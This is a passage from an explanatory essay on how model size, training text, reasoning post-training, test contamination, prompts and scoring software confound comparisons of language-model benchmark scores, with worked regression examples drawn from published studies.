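which here is 5 + 20 × (0.8 − 0) = 21. Testing more models doesn't help, since a thousand of them would give the same wrong answer more precisely. Comparing only the models without reasoning training does help, because 45 − 40 gives the correct 5 points. But if every large model had received the training, there would be no such group to compare, and no statistical method could split the 25-point gap without further assumptions.

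The bias can also run the other way. If all the small models had reasoning training and none of the large ones did, the large models would score 15 points lower, and increasing size would seem to reduce scores.

### Better text at the same size

*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) describes a model with 949 million parameters that beats several larger ones at mathematics. It had part of this lead before any fine-tuning. The table compares its base version with other base models on GSM8K's grade-school word problems and on the average of eight common-sense tests.

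| Base model | Parameters | GSM8K | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.60 billion | 60.9% | 55.3% |
| MobileLLM-R1 | 0.95 billion | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 6.8% | 58.4% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.48 billion | 39.8% | 61.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.71 billion | 31.8% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.03 billion | 76.2% | 60.9% |

Common-sense scores tend to rise with model size, and all fall within 8 points of each other. Mathematics scores span 69 points and are more closely related to who developed the model than to its size.

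To choose its training text, Zhao's team trained models on a mixture of sources, leaving out one at a time, and measured the change in loss on sample texts about code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out educational web pages raised the loss most in all three areas. Leaving out code raised it for mathematics as well as coding, and code helped mathematics more than a collection of mathematical web pages helped coding. Wikipedia helped little with either. A developer who swaps some web text for code can therefore raise a mathematics score without changing the number of parameters or tokens.

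Zhao's team trained MobileLLM-R1 on 4.2 trillion tokens, against 36 trillion for Qwen3. MobileLLM-R1 has 59% more parameters than Qwen3 0.6B, so comparing the two does not hold size constant. The team also included the practice questions that accompany GSM8K and seven other tests, which made up just under 1% of the last 100 billion tokens before fine-tuning. These are separate from the test questions, but they probably raise scores on those eight tests more than they improve reasoning in general.

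Training settings also affect scores, and parameter and token counts don't reflect them. Zhao and colleagues trained the same model on about a trillion tokens at four learning rates, which control how much each step changes the parameters. All four versions scored 27% to 28% on MMLU at that point. After further training on more selective text, the version with the highest rate scored 36.3% and the one with the lowest scored 27.6%.

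Models from different developers also differ in how well they recall facts. In the test where models listed scholarly references, Smith and colleagues found that Llama models did better than expected for their size, and Gemma and Qwen models did worse. They suggest that the cause is the training procedure or the choice of training text.

### Post-training and competition mathematics

The most striking result from Zhao's team is on AIME, the American mathematics competition. MobileLLM-R1 scored 15.5% on the 2024 problems, while the 1.48-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 0.6% and the 1.71-billion-parameter SmolLM2 scored 0.3%. This is the reversed bias from the invented example, because MobileLLM-R1 was trained on millions of long worked solutions and the two larger models were not. Vikas Chandra, one of the researchers, conceded in a blog post, *Does Reasoning Require Scale?* (2026), that the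 comparison "isn't quite fair", and attributed the gap to training method instead of parameter count.

For a fairer comparison, the researchers also gave all three models the same reasoning training, which was one pass through a set of worked solutions. They then tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Parameters | As released | After the same reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|
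| MobileLLM-R1 | 0.95 billion | 74.0% | 57.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 1.48 billion | 19.2% | 53.0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.71 billion | 19.2% | 41.4% |

MobileLLM-R1 scores lower in the last column because its released version had four passes. Its lead over OLMo 2 shrank from 55 points to 5, so most of the original gap came from post-training. The remaining 5 points probably come from the earlier training text. The released OLMo 2 scored slightly higher on GSM8K (69.7% to 67.5%), so even in the unfair comparison, which model came out ahead depended on the choice of test.

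Post-training can change scores greatly at a fixed size. Three other models in the paper, each with 1.54 billion parameters, scored 2.5%, 29.1% and 49.7% on the same AIME problems. The first, Qwen2.5 1.5B, had ordinary instruction tuning, and the other two had reasoning training. But size still mattered among models with reasoning training. Qwen3 0.6B scored 11.3%, and Qwen3 1.7B, with 3.4 times the parameters, scored 47.0%. Chandra's explanation holds for the three models in the headline comparison, but more parameters can still raise scores substantially in competition mathematics.

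Post-training raises different scores depending on the data used. When Zhao's team fine-tuned its model on mathematical solutions alone, the model scored 57.4% on MATH and solved none of a set of recent programming problems. When fine-tuned on code alone instead, it scored 16.2% on MATH and solved 12.0% of the programming problems.

### Reasoning training compared with a larger model

*Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) is a cleaner experiment that varies size and reasoning training separately. A large teacher model, Qwen3-235B, answered every training question twice, once briefly and once with its reasoning written out. The researchers then trained five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model on either the brief answers or the long ones, a method called distillation. Only the form of the answers differed between the two kinds of training. The table gives average scores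 on two of the paper's four groups of tests.

| Parameters | Open-ended mathematics, brief answers | Open-ended mathematics, reasoning | General multiple choice, brief answers | General multiple choice, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7% | 22.4% | 49.6% | 43.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1% | 43.7% | 65.2% | 65.0% |
| 3 billion | 39.9% | 55.4% | 72.0% | 75.6% |
| 7 billion | 45.0% | 66.3% | 79.1% | 84.2% |
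| 14 billion | 53.6% | 74.7% | 82.3% | 90.4% |

These scores give a real version of the invented example if the 1.5-billion model with brief answers is the old small model and the 14-billion model with reasoning is the new large one. The gap between them in open-ended mathematics is 50.6 points. Size accounts for 29.5 of those points if the comparison uses the models with brief answers, or 31.0 if it uses the ones with reasoning. Reasoning training accounts for the other 20 or so. Attributing the whole gap to size would exaggerate its effect by about two thirds, though size still accounts for more than half of the gap.

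The effect of reasoning training also varies between models, whereas the invented example assumed it adds a fixed number of points. On general multiple choice, it lowered the smallest model's score by 6 points and raised the largest model's by 8. Subtracting the same amount from every model with reasoning training would therefore be wrong for most of them.

Models with reasoning training write much longer answers, so Boizard and colleagues also compared models at equal compute. Larger models with brief answers then usually did better than smaller models with reasoning. On general multiple choice, a 7-billion-parameter model with brief answers needed a fifth of the training compute of a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model to reach similar accuracy. On open-ended mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model matched a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with 1.6 times less training compute.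 The researchers conclude that reasoning was at least as efficient on open-ended questions at 7 billion parameters and above, but this is inconsistent with their statement that no reasoning model matched a brief-answer model of equal training compute at any size.

The formula for training compute counts only fine-tuning. It leaves out pretraining, which takes more than twice as much compute for a 7-billion-parameter model as for a 3-billion-parameter one on the same text. The comparison is therefore right for someone who downloads a free base model, but it can't settle whether a developer starting from nothing would need less compute to raise scores by increasing model size or by adding reasoning training.

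### How much of the gain comes from writing more

Unlike its base model, a reasoning model has been trained to reason, and it uses more inference compute on each question. Epoch AI, a research organization, tried to measure the effect of both differences in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). It fitted a curve to the scores and estimated training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much training compute a GPT model would need to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute. Estimates for other tests and models ranged from about 1 to 100 times, with 10 in the middle. The reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors, so someone who explained scores by training compute alone would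 expect o1 and GPT-4o to score nearly the same.

To split the gain, Epoch AI compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it treated as the predecessor. It estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking each contributed about half. The gain is measured as a multiple of compute, so a tenfold gain would split into two steps of about 3.2 times each. Epoch AI points out two weaknesses in the estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even without extended thinking, so some of the gain credited to training comes from longer answers. Anthropic also hasn't said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training.

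Toby Ord of the University of Oxford uses the same data to argue that training contributed less. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord compares the two Claude models at equal answer length and finds the older model only slightly below the line through the newer one's scores. Ord attributes most of the gain to the newer model's answers being about 30 times longer, but also credits the training with making such long answers useful. If that is right, the two contributions can't be fully separated, because a model without the training might gain little from the extra length.

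Ord then uses OpenAI's charts for o1 to estimate how much reinforcement learning compute it takes to match a gain from inference compute. On AIME, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first on a logarithmic scale, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute takes about 100 × 100 = 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and its successor o3 fits this estimate, with the score rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

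Ord had to read these slopes off OpenAI's graphs, and the company has not published training curves for any other test. The estimate for inference compute has more evidence behind it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved at a similar rate on AIME-style problems, as did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A 60-point rise from longer answers alone is bigger than most of the differences that researchers have attributed to size. A newer model tested at its highest setting has this advantage over any older model that answers immediately.

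How much reasoning helps depends on the test. Epoch AI found essentially no gain from reasoning on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and little on guessing where a photograph was taken or on creative writing. Gains were largest in mathematics, perhaps because a computer can check the answers, which makes it easy for developers to train on them. GPT-5.4 did better on letter-string analogies with scrambled alphabets at higher reasoning settings, which suggests that reasoning helps with these analogies as it does with mathematics.

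### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. It raises scores through recall, and the gain can look like an effect of size. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Scores stayed near their lowest level with up to 10 copies and jumped at around 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

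The researchers then reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them. Scores fell to almost zero at every size, so the larger models' lead had come entirely from better recall. These models were too small to solve competition problems, whereas a model that can solve some of them would keep part of its score. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that adding clean text weakened the effect of the copies, so the effect of contamination doesn't automatically grow with the amount of training data.

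Test questions that leak into fine-tuning data can matter as much. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3% on six tests after fine-tuning on about 14,000 examples that included three full copies of each test. The same model averaged 42.5% after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples.

Released models show signs of contamination too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each of 500 MATH problems and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these unfinished questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. Neither model could complete any of the problems that became public after both models were released. The two models are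 about the same size, and comparing their MATH scores would show little about the effect of anything except exposure to the test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, a newer model, and no sign of it in Llama or OLMo.

Contamination can also distort the measured effect of post-training. Researchers had found that Qwen2.5 models got better at MATH after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers at random. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with arithmetic problems that a program had just generated, so the problems could not have been in the training data. Only correct rewards steadily improved performance. The team concluded that random rewards had mainly helped the model retrieve what it had memorized.

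*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) found much heavier contamination. The researchers gave four public base models a test question and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other questions from the same test, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a widely used coding test, and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% and 0.8%. The researchers then recalculated the average score over 20 tests, counting every leaked question as wrong.

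| Base model | Original average | With leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

After the correction, ERNIE falls from first to last, and its GSM8K score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%. The corrected score is surely too low, because the correction is harsh: a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorized. But the check also misses leaks that the model would reproduce in different words. The corrected ranking is therefore only a rough guide, though the original is clearly unreliable.

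The same researchers tested two post-trained models on 89 coding tasks and on slightly altered versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. On 9 of the 63 tasks in another coding test, Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output included grading rules that weren't in its instructions, while the earlier Kimi-K3 did this on one task. The newer release appears to have learned more about the test, which makes contamination a confounder when comparing models by release date.

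An altered task can be harder than the original, which would lower scores even without a leak. Lewis and Mitchell could rule this out for their simplest scrambled-alphabet problems because people found them no harder than the originals.

Newly written tests avoid the need to alter old ones. *MathArena* (2025) tested models on competitions soon after they took place. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on AIME 2024 than on AIME 2025, which the paper takes as a sign of contamination in the older test. New tests can also be contaminated, since eight of the AIME 2025 problems closely resembled problems already online.

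A common way to check whether a model saw test material in training is to look for a drop in scores on questions that appeared after its training cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting text. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) found that the drop depends on how researchers write the questions. Three models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on fill-in-the-blank questions when the mathematics papers behind them appeared after the cutoff. But when another language model had turned the papers' theorems into new problems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on the later papers. Rewriting seems to remove most of the benefit of having read the source, so a model may have trained on the material even if its scores don't drop.

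### Prompts and scoring

Researchers can't always prompt an old and a new model in the same way. When Lewis and Mitchell compared three OpenAI models, GPT-3 accepted a single block of text, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 required a list of messages with assigned roles. They tried three wordings and kept the one that worked best across the models.

The prompt format can change a score substantially. Wu and colleagues found that wrapping questions in the official chat format sharply lowered the MATH scores of Qwen2.5 base models, which had never seen that format in pretraining. Much of those models' apparent gain from reinforcement learning came from recovering this loss. In results from Zhao and colleagues, SmolLM2 1.7B solved 35.4% of one set of programming problems when the prompt included three solved examples, but only 0.6% of HumanEval, where the prompt had none. MobileLLM-R1 scored 39.2% and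 46.3% on the same two tests. SmolLM2's large gap probably reflects how it handles a prompt without examples more than its ability to program.

Changing a prompt's wording doesn't always change a model's score much. Patel, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating prompt engineering on GPT-3.5's performance in USMLE-style medical calculations*, asked GPT-3.5 the same medical questions with a plain instruction, with a request to reason step by step, and with more detailed advice on solving problems. On 500 clinical questions, it scored 54.0%, 54.8% and 51.4% respectively, and the differences could be due to chance.

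Scoring software can add errors. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program for grading mathematics answers accepted only about 70% of the test's own correct solutions. They and its developers fixed the program in August 2025, so a model scored before then may look worse than an equally good one scored later.

### When nobody outside the company knows the size

All of these corrections require knowing how large the models are, and for many of the strongest ones, only the companies that built them know. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, and published papers give very different numbers. Chandrasekharan and Jacob (2025), in *Bridging neuroscience and AI*, write that GPT-4 has "more than a trillion parameters". Patel and colleagues list it as "estimated to have over 10 trillion parameters". Neither paper gives a source next to its figure. *Fundamentals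 of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) estimates about 17 trillion if GPT-4 followed the 2020 scaling law and about 1.1 trillion if it is a mixture-of-experts model.

The estimated gain from each doubling in size depends on the parameter count assumed for GPT-4. Suppose GPT-4 beats the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by 10 points on some test. If GPT-4 had 1 trillion parameters, it would be 2.5 doublings larger, and the gain would be 4 points per doubling. If it had 10 trillion, it would be 5.8 doublings larger, and the gain would be 1.7 points per doubling. Both calculations would also attribute to size the effects of everything else that changed between the two models.

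Researchers have tried to estimate the sizes of models whose developers don't disclose them. According to Li, estimates from the cost of running a model are uncertain by a factor of two or more, because they depend on guesses about hardware and software. Li instead estimates size from how well a model recalls obscure facts, but gives wide ranges. For models with heavy safety training, these estimates are only lower bounds, because such models decline to answer some questions they could have got right. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, uses how accurately a model reproduces well-known texts, and also obtains lower bounds. Estimates based on recall can help to rank models by size, but they can't be used to test whether larger models know more, because they already assume that recall reveals size.

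Even developers who let anyone download their models leave out much of the information needed for a fair comparison. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 such releases against 24 criteria. The documentation met the criterion for the amount of training text in 37 releases, for the mix of subjects in 3, for the compute of the final training run in 2, and for overlap between training text and tests in none. The criteria are strict, and a report that listed chip hours without the counting method could receive no credit. Disclosure is not improving either, since in 24 pairs of successive releases, the later one met fewer criteria in 11 and more in 6.

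### Which designs remove which confounder

Each of the experiments above holds some of these differences fixed and leaves others free.

| Design | Differences it removes | Differences that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Train several sizes from scratch on the same text, as Brown and colleagues did | training text, post-training, age | whether one recipe suits every size |
| Give all base models the same fine-tuning, as in the second test by Zhao and colleagues | last stage of training | pretraining text, architecture, training settings |
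| Train each size on brief and on long answers from one teacher, as Boizard and colleagues did | base model, training questions | length of the answers at test time |
| Compare models at equal answer length, as Ord did | number of tokens written | training of every kind |
| Use newly generated problems, as Wu and colleagues did | contamination | familiarity with that type of problem |
| Alter known problems and give them to people too, as Lewis and Mitchell did | recall of exact questions, added difficulty | everything about how developers trained the models |

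Only the first design isolates the effect of size, while comparing the four GPT-3 variants isolates the effect of post-training. Researchers could also combine designs by testing models of different sizes that were trained on the same text and fine-tuned the same way, using a fixed answer length and newly generated analogies. This would remove most of the confounders at once, but none of the analogy studies so far has done it.

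## Regressions that separate size, data and training method

Training such a set of models would be expensive, so researchers often take models that already exist and use statistics to separate the things their developers changed together. The usual tool is a linear regression, which predicts each model's score from several explanatory variables at once:

score = a + b₁ × log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ × log₁₀(tokens) + b₃ × method + error

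The method variable is 1 for models with a certain kind of post-training and 0 for models without it. The fitting procedure chooses the constants that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The coefficient b₁ is then the expected difference in score between two models with the same number of training tokens and the same method, when one has ten times as many parameters as the other. In the invented example of old small and new large models, a regression on size alone would give a b₁ of 21 points, and adding the method variable would lower it to the true value of 5. Each coefficient has a standard error, which is the typical size of its chance error. By convention, an effect is called significant if its coefficient is at least about two standard errors from zero.

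R² is the share of the variance in scores that the regression's variables account for. If the squared distances of the scores from their average add up to 100, and the squared errors of the regression add up to 56, then R² = 1 − 56/100 = 0.44. R² describes the particular group of models in the regression and doesn't measure how strong an effect is.

### False beliefs in 41 models

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) ran this regression on a test of whether models track what a character knows. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage, and while he is out Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the right answer is the garage. In other versions David sees the move, so the right answer is the fridge. The test has 12 stories with 16 versions each. The researchers compared the probabilities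 a model gave to the two places, so guessing would score 50% and no model could write out its reasoning first.

The 41 open models came from five families and scored 56.4% on average, against 82.7% for people. A regression of score on parameters, training tokens and instruction tuning had an R² of 0.44. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 8 more points (standard error 2). This is about 2.4 points per doubling, close to the roughly 3 that GPT-3 gained on SAT analogies. Neither training tokens nor instruction tuning had a significant effect.

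Size alone did not determine scores, though. The best score, 74.5%, came from versions of OLMo 2 13B, which is less than half the size of the largest OLMo 2 model in the sample. In a separate run with larger models, including several with 70 billion parameters or more, none scored above 73.4%.

The stories contain every fact a solver needs, so larger models' greater factual knowledge can't easily explain the effect of size here. The effect might also be underestimated, because only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move, and a model that guesses scores about 50% whatever its size.

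### A guessing game with 19 models

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition*, got a very different result from a four-button game. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and then names the biased one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, people were right about 61%, and the best possible strategy is right about 68%.

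The researchers fitted regressions to the success rates of 19 open models. Architecture here means whether a model uses a mixture of experts.

| Explanatory variables | R² |
|---|---|
| Size | 0.088 |
| Architecture | 0.416 |
| Training method | 0.862 |
| Size and training method | 0.889 |
| Training method and architecture | 0.906 |
| All three | 0.908 |

Size alone explained 8.8% of the variance in scores. In a sample of 19 models, a variable unrelated to the scores would explain 5.6% on average (1/18), so 8.8% is only slightly more than chance would produce. Adding size to a regression on training method raised R² by 0.027, a fifth of the variance that training method had left unexplained.

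The training-method variable sorts the models into reasoning models, models that wrote out steps although the instructions asked for a single letter, and models that the researchers limited to a single token. It therefore reflects inference compute as well as training, because the groups differ in how much they wrote before answering.

Four of the 19 models account for the result, and they are the only reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.5 and an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Each model's success rate is the best strategy's 68% minus the two kinds of loss in the paper's tables. At their highest reasoning settings, the four succeeded in 53% to 61% of games, and none of the other 15 models got above 40%. Llama 3.1 405B managed about 33%, while the DeepSeek model, with a fiftieth of the parameters, managed 53%. A variable that picks out those four models will explain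 most of the variance, but it will also include the effect of anything else they share. Three of them use a mixture of experts, which probably explains much of architecture's R² of 0.416.

### Why the two studies disagree

Trott's sample had no models tested with long written reasoning, and this alone could produce the gap in R². Suppose size accounts for 40 units of variance in both samples and other differences account for 50. Without reasoning models, the R² for size is 40/90 = 0.44. If reasoning training adds 365 units to the other sample, the R² for size there is only 40/455 = 0.088, even though size has the same effect in both.

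The button scores fit this account. A line fitted to the 15 models without reasoning training rises by roughly 3 points for every tenfold increase in parameters, with an R² of about 0.25. Size seems to have a modest effect among these models, and the much larger effect of reasoning training hides it in the full sample. The sample also has the reversed bias from the invented example, because its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had no reasoning training and one of its smaller models did.

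The tasks also differ. A false-belief story requires one inference from a short text, while the button game requires a tally of up to 15 colors. Guiomar and colleagues print the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b on one game. At the low setting, the model wrote that button C had twice shown red and chose C, which was wrong. At the high setting, it listed every round, counted three reds in four presses for A and five in seven for C, and correctly chose A. Writing out the steps helps a great deal with counting, but would presumably help less with the false-belief story.

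A third study, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect for size than for reasoning training. It gave open models grade-school word problems in 15 languages, generated from templates so that the models couldn't have memorized the exact questions. In a regression predicting the log-odds of a right answer, an increase of one standard deviation in log size added 1.77, which multiplies the odds by about 5.9 and would take a model from 50% to 85%. (The paper's results section gives 1.88.) Reasoning training added 0.67, enough to go from 50% to 66%. But the study prompted every model to solve the problems step by step, so the models without reasoning training could also work through them in writing, whereas many such models could write only one letter in the button game.

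### What other features add to scale

Regressions can also measure how well scale predicts a score and whether other information improves the prediction. In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) studied 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. They first predicted each model's scores from only its parameter count and number of training tokens, then added features of its architecture and training text, such as the percentage of code.

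They used a large set of decision trees instead of a straight-line formula. The trees divide the models into groups by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model has more than a certain number of parameters. They fitted the trees to two thirds of the models and predicted the scores of the remaining third, repeating this until each third had been predicted. The table gives the average error of these predictions, in percentage points of accuracy for all but the last two rows. Those two rows use the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer, multiplied by 100.

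| Test | Content | Predicting the median score | Scale only | All features | Cut in error from added features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | last word of a passage | 16.89 | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | everyday scenes | 12.26 | 3.93 | 3.18 | 19% |
| TruthfulQA | popular misconceptions | 3.72 | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |
| GSM8K | grade-school math | 15.65 | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| ARC Challenge | school science | 13.23 | 4.36 | 3.67 | 16% |
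| HumanEval | programming | 11.79 | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| MMLU | exam questions | 12.25 | 3.97 | 3.54 | 11% |
| Winogrande | common sense | 10.14 | 3.39 | 3.09 | 9% |
| LogiQA2 | logical reasoning | 12.62 | 4.74 | 4.60 | 3% |
| MathQA | math word problems | 7.57 | 2.83 | 2.75 | 3% |

The extra features improved the prediction on every test, but most of the predictive power came from scale. On LogiQA2, the test closest to pure reasoning, parameter and token counts cut the error by 62%, and the other features Liu and colleagues recorded cut the remaining error by only 3%. They suggest that the Brier score may partly explain this, because it responds less to sudden changes in ability. The sample also excludes post-trained models, so it leaves out the effect of post-training, which mattered most in the button game.

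The measured gains from added features are probably a little too large. Liu and colleagues kept a feature if it lowered the prediction error on these same 92 models, which favors features that helped by chance. Models from one family can also fall on both sides of a random split, so some features may lower the error by identifying the family.

The form of a regression can matter more than adding features to it. On GSM8K, a linear formula in log parameters and log tokens was off by 11.03 points on average, compared with 6.04 for tree models given the same two numbers. The training experiments found that extra size helps only a model that has had enough text. Trees can capture this pattern, but a linear formula can't because it gives each variable one fixed coefficient. Trott's regression has the same linear form, so it could miss an effect of tokens that depends on size.

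Liu and colleagues checked some of their findings by training models, which is unusual for this kind of study. Their regressions suggested that about 8% code in the training data is best for tests of everyday language, and 15% to 25% is best for balancing language with programming. Results from 460-million-parameter models trained on different mixtures largely matched these estimates.

### Why finding no effect of tokens is weak evidence

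Trott's regression found no significant effect of training tokens, but a regression can easily miss a real one. One reason is collinearity, which occurs when two explanatory variables rise together so closely that their effects are hard to tell apart. The variance inflation factor measures how much this costs:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

In a regression with two explanatory variables, the variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between them. If log parameters and log tokens correlate at 0.9, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3. The variance of each coefficient is then about 5.3 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated, and the standard error is √5.3 ≈ 2.3 times as large.

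Suppose that training on ten times as many tokens adds 5 points, and that the standard error would be 2 points without collinearity. The effect would be 2.5 standard errors from zero, and a typical study would detect it. If the correlation between the predictors is 0.9, the standard error rises to 4.6 points. The effect is then only 1.1 standard errors from zero, and a typical study would report no significant effect. Restoring the lost precision would take 5.3 times as many models, or about 216 instead of 41. At a correlation of 0.99, it would take 50 times as many.

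The loss formula from the training experiments has the same weakness. If every model in a set has 20 tokens per parameter and both exponents are 0.35, the data term is B/(20N)^0.35, or about 0.35 × B/N^0.35, which is proportional to the size term, A/N^0.35. Constants of A = 500 and B = 1,000 give a total of 850/N^0.35, and so do A = 150 and B = 2,000. Both versions add 0.60 to the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model in the set. But if a developer trained that model on 400 tokens per parameter, the first version would predict 0.44 and the second 0.28. More runs at 20 tokens per parameter could not show which version is right.

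Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, proved this for several scaling formulas and showed that exponents that are merely close cause nearly as much trouble. They trained about 1,900 small models, with 5 million to 77 million parameters. In 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, formulas fitted to a grid of sizes and token counts predicted the loss of new models better than formulas fitted to 12 fixed ratios, from 1 to 5 tokens per parameter. On training runs published by other groups, grid-like selections did better only about half the time. Still, calculating what percentage of an improvement comes from size and what percentage from data requires models whose size and data vary separately. Hoffmann's runs meet this condition, because they ranged from about 0.04 to 341 tokens per parameter.

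A narrow range of values has a similar effect, since halving the spread of a variable doubles the standard error of its coefficient. If every model in a sample had been trained on between 5 trillion and 15 trillion tokens, an effect of 5 points per tenfold increase would separate the two extremes by only 2.4 points. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, size correlated with score at 0.56 across 17 models, but the correlation was no longer significant once the researchers left out three commercial models whose sizes they had estimated. With only 14 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so a moderate one would not reach significance.

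The token count is also a crude measure of data. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model would learn nothing from a trillion tokens if they were all the word "the". When a variable measures something poorly, its coefficient tends to shrink towards zero.

### Models that share a family

An ordinary regression treats every model as independent evidence, but Trott's 41 models come from five developers. At least 21 are instruction-tuned versions of base models and have the same parameter counts and numbers of pretraining tokens as the originals. When Trott and colleagues compared the models' answers passage by passage, the models clustered strongly by family.

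This matters most for tokens, because developers often train every size in a family on a similar amount of text. EleutherAI trained all its Pythia models on the same 300 billion tokens or so. The token count is then close to being a label for the family, and a regression can't separate the effect of more text from that of the developer's other choices. For a variable that is the same within each family, the effective number of models is roughly

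n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between the scores of two models in the same family. With 41 models, about eight per family and a correlation of 0.5, it is 41/4.5, or about nine models.

Researchers can account for differences between model families with a random effect, which gives each family its own baseline score. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a study of what models infer about made-up things from words that link sentences, includes one in its regression of accuracy on size. Enevoldsen and colleagues include random effects for the family, the individual model, the language and the problem template. Random effects give a more reliable standard error for size, which varies within families, but they can't make the estimate for training tokens reliable if the token count hardly varies within any family.

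Most regressions can't include the number of training tokens. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had public parameter counts for 103 models and no other usable measure of scale. Those counts correlated at 0.69 with the paper's measure of how well a model works out a task. None of the analogy studies so far has reported a regression with both parameters and tokens.

Enevoldsen and colleagues came closer to separating size from data by testing each model in 15 languages. The amount of text on the web differs greatly between those languages, regardless of a model's size. They measured this amount by the number of pages in each language in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of that number added 0.77 to the log-odds of a right answer, a little under half the effect of size. Larger models lost less accuracy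 in languages with little text. They estimate that a 32-billion-parameter model working in Marathi does about as well as a 10-billion-parameter model working in English.

The arithmetic is the same in every language, so this supports the view that more text raises scores on reasoning problems. However, a model needs text in the language of the question to understand the problem and write out a solution, and it could gain much less from more text in a language it already knows well. The page count is also only a proxy for the text each developer used. Apertus's developers trained it on 40% English text, but it did worse in English than in the other languages on average.

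## Regressions of benchmark scores on training compute

Researchers who can't separate the effects of model size and training tokens can still estimate their joint effect by using training compute, which is proportional to their product. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) did this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, predicting the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam. They wanted to know whether leading developers have a "secret sauce" (techniques of their own that raise scores beyond what compute can explain).

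### Converting progress into compute

Their equation adds up four influences on a score:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

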